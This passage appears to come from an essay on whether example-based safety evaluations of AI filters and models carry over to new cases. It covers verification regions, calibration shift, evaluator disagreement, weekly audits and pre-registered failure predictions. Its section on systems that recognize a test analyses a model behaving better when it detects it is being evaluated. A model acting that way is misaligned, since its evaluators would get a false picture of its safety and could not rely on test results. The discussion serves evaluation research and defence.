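Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the regions around known examples where a network can be proved correct are far too small to cover new cases, even for handwritten digits. They measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One test image of a 1 was 0.53 away from the closest training image, but changing that training image by at most 0.2 was enough to make the network classify it as an 8. A region around the training image large enough to include the test image would therefore also have included an image the network gets wrong, so it would have been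 impossible to prove the network correct throughout that region.

Any two images of the same handwritten digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest change that a 2021 verification contest allowed. Geng and colleagues report that regions around the training images covered none of the test images, because new handwriting isn't a small alteration of old handwriting.

Geng and colleagues propose describing each digit by what happens inside the network. Their method has three steps:

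1. They run the training images of a digit through the network and record which neurons are active for each image.
2. They keep the neurons that are active for at least 99% of these images, or inactive for at least 99%. Together, these form the digit's activation pattern.
3. They use a verification program to check whether the network gives the right label to every possible input with this pattern.

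For the digit 1, the proof succeeded, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) had the pattern. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images had their digit's pattern. A looser pattern for the digit 1, which kept only neurons that behave the same way for all training images, fitted 99% of the test images of a 1 but also eight images of other digits.

This covers far more new cases than regions around examples do. However, the proof shows only that the network classifies every input with the pattern as a 1, which may not be correct for every such input. The pattern comes from the network, so if the network had learned the wrong concept, the pattern could reflect the same mistake. One test image with the pattern for 1 had the label 7, which Geng and colleagues take as a sign that the data are imperfect. They may well be right, but someone had to look at the image to judge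 that.

For the filter, the regions would consist of requests that differ from a labeled one by a few synonyms, and most new requests would fall outside every region.

### Results that did not carry over

Shen measured what happens when a safety setting moves from one set of questions to another. Eleven small language models answered multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were. A threshold then decided which answers to accept and which questions to pass to a person. Shen set thresholds for five of the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so that no more than 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The same thresholds gave these results on TruthfulQA:

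| Model | Questions answered without a person | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

All five models exceeded the limit, the worst by more than 30 percentage points. Adjusting the stated confidence to the new questions brought Gemma3-12B within one percentage point of the limit, but the model then answered only 35% of them on its own. The adjustment did not help Llama3.1-8B, which was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

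The largest overshoots probably exaggerate the usual loss, because TruthfulQA's questions are designed to mislead, and Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B had not qualified for a statistical guarantee even on ARC. But Qwen2.5-7B did qualify on ARC and still exceeded the limit by almost 11 points on TruthfulQA, which the guarantee did not cover.

A finding can also fail to carry over when a different evaluator judges the same cases. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models judge the same answers from a medical chatbot, including whether each answer advised the patient to see a doctor. Answers to messages with few details gave this advice more often than answers to detailed messages according to OLMo, but less often according to Qwen. Both differences were statistically significant.

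Across comparisons between evaluators, kappa averaged only 0.118. The evaluators had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably agree more. There were no human labels to show which evaluator was right. But the contradiction shows that an evaluator's consistent mistakes can produce a statistically significant result.

### Systems that recognize a test

Generalizing from test results assumes that a system treats a test case as it would treat the same case in real use. A capable model may notice signs of a test, such as an invented company or an unusually neat dilemma, and behave differently. If it recognizes every test, the results can't show whether it refuses harmful requests in general or only during tests, just as the emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue".

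Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of the cases that it recognizes as tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognizes 90% of the test cases, its measured failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

The chatbot then has a 42% chance of passing the 299-case acceptance test. A chatbot that failed 2% of the time everywhere would have about a 0.2% chance of passing. Adding more test cases of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.29% failure rate.

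A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Evaluators can check by removing the signs that a case is a test and comparing failure rates, or by looking separately at the cases the model didn't recognize. But the second method stops working if the model recognizes nearly every case. If it fails to recognize only ten of 1,000 cases and passes all ten, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

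This problem is less likely to affect the filter than a chatbot or an agent. The filter processes one request at a time, and if the company tests it on stored requests from real users, those requests may contain no sign of a test. An agent that works for hours in a simulated office has many more opportunities to detect that the office is simulated.

### People learn from examples too

Defenders of examples can reply that children learn words like "harmful" and "dog" without being given definitions. They hear each word applied to a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones, mostly as other people do. If limited examples could never convey a concept, people would not have these concepts.

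This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that examples can never be enough, but it does not show that they were enough for this particular filter. One person's judgment of a new case is usually a good guide to another's, because people have similar bodies and needs and correct one another all their lives. A filter may instead have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harm in the examples, such as an angry tone. By the standard of shared practice, the reason to trust a filter is the same as for a person, that its judgments of new cases agree with other people's, and someone has to check those cases.

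### Models that already know human concepts

Another reply is that a modern language model has already learned the familiar senses of "harmful" before it sees the 1,000 labels. It learned them from a vast amount of human writing, in which "green" is common and "grue" hardly occurs outside philosophy. The labels only need to show which of these senses the company has in mind. This is plausible and may explain why such models do so well with few examples.

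*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how well models fill in what people leave unsaid. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of the instructions, and checked whether the outputs met them anyway. The outputs often did, but inconsistently, and model updates were more likely to harm behavior on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Putting all the requirements into one prompt made performance worse, so the problem can't easily be fixed by stating everything.

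Consistent answers do not show that a model has understood correctly either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and had them write ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, although the description allowed more than one reading. The models often missed the intended reading. So the company can't conclude that a verdict is the one it wanted just because the filter returns it ten times in a row.

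The same study also supports the use of examples. On two other sets, where the descriptions included sample inputs with the right outputs, leaving out details did much less damage, though it still did some. Examples seem to rule out some, but not all, of the ways a capable model could misread what people mean.

### Auditing real use

The strongest practical reply is that the company can have people label a new random sample of real requests every week instead of relying on old examples, so the sample changes as language and users change. These audits also make it harder for the system to distort the results by recognizing a test, provided it cannot tell which conversations people will later review.

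An audit is slow to find rare problems, though. Suppose a new slang term appears in 0.1% of requests, and the filter gets all of these wrong. A weekly sample of 299 requests has only a 26% chance of including one of them. After ten weeks, the chance is about 95%. If users send a million requests a week, the filter will have made 10,000 of these mistakes by then. That may be tolerable if the mistakes are needless refusals, but not if they are instructions for making a poison.

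The company can shorten the delay by sampling extra requests that involve unfamiliar topics or words that have recently become common. It could also release changes to a small share of users first, so that fewer people are exposed before the first audit. Neither measure helps much against someone who studies the filter and sends a single dangerous request in a form nobody has used before.

The labelers' standard may also change. To check this, the company can mix some of the original 1,000 requests, unmarked, into each audit. If labelers now call many of these requests harmless when earlier labelers called them harmful, a rise in the measured failure rate may come from a new understanding of "harmful" rather than from new kinds of requests.

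### Predictions registered in advance

An audit shows how the filter did last week. To find out whether known examples are a guide to later cases, the company can make predictions before those cases exist:

1. It fixes the version of the filter, the labeling instructions and the way it recruits labelers.
2. It registers a predicted failure rate for a future month with an outside body, along with a range for the number of failures. It makes separate predictions for groups of requests that could cause trouble, such as those in a new language.
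3. When the month is over, it draws a random sample of that month's requests. Labelers judge them without seeing the filter's verdicts or the predictions.
4. It publishes the results, whether or not they match the predictions.

For example, the company might predict a failure rate of 0.5%. If that is right, a random sample of 4,000 requests will contain between 12 and 29 failures about 96% of the time. If the rate has risen to 1%, the sample will contain more than 29 failures about 95% of the time, and the prediction will fail.

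One correct prediction could be luck, so the company needs a series of them. Suppose it makes 12 monthly predictions, each with a range that should hold 95% of the time. If the predictions are as good as it says and the misses are independent, the chance of three or more misses is about 2%. The ranges also have to be narrow enough to be useful, since a predicted failure rate of 0% to 100% is never wrong. A simple check is whether the predictions do better than assuming that each month will be like the one before.

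People who doubt that the examples carry over to other cases can register their own predictions. For example, they might predict that the overall rate will hold but the rate for Swahili requests will triple. This would turn a general disagreement about induction into a specific one that 300 labeled Swahili requests might settle.

Predictions for quiet months are easy, because the requests will be much like those in the original sample. Predictions are more informative for months when something changes, such as a launch in another country or a sudden increase in users half the usual age. If the company's predicted ranges hold through several such changes, it has some reason to rely on them for the next change of a similar kind. If they hold only in quiet months, the company should label a new sample after every change before claiming anything about how well the filter works.
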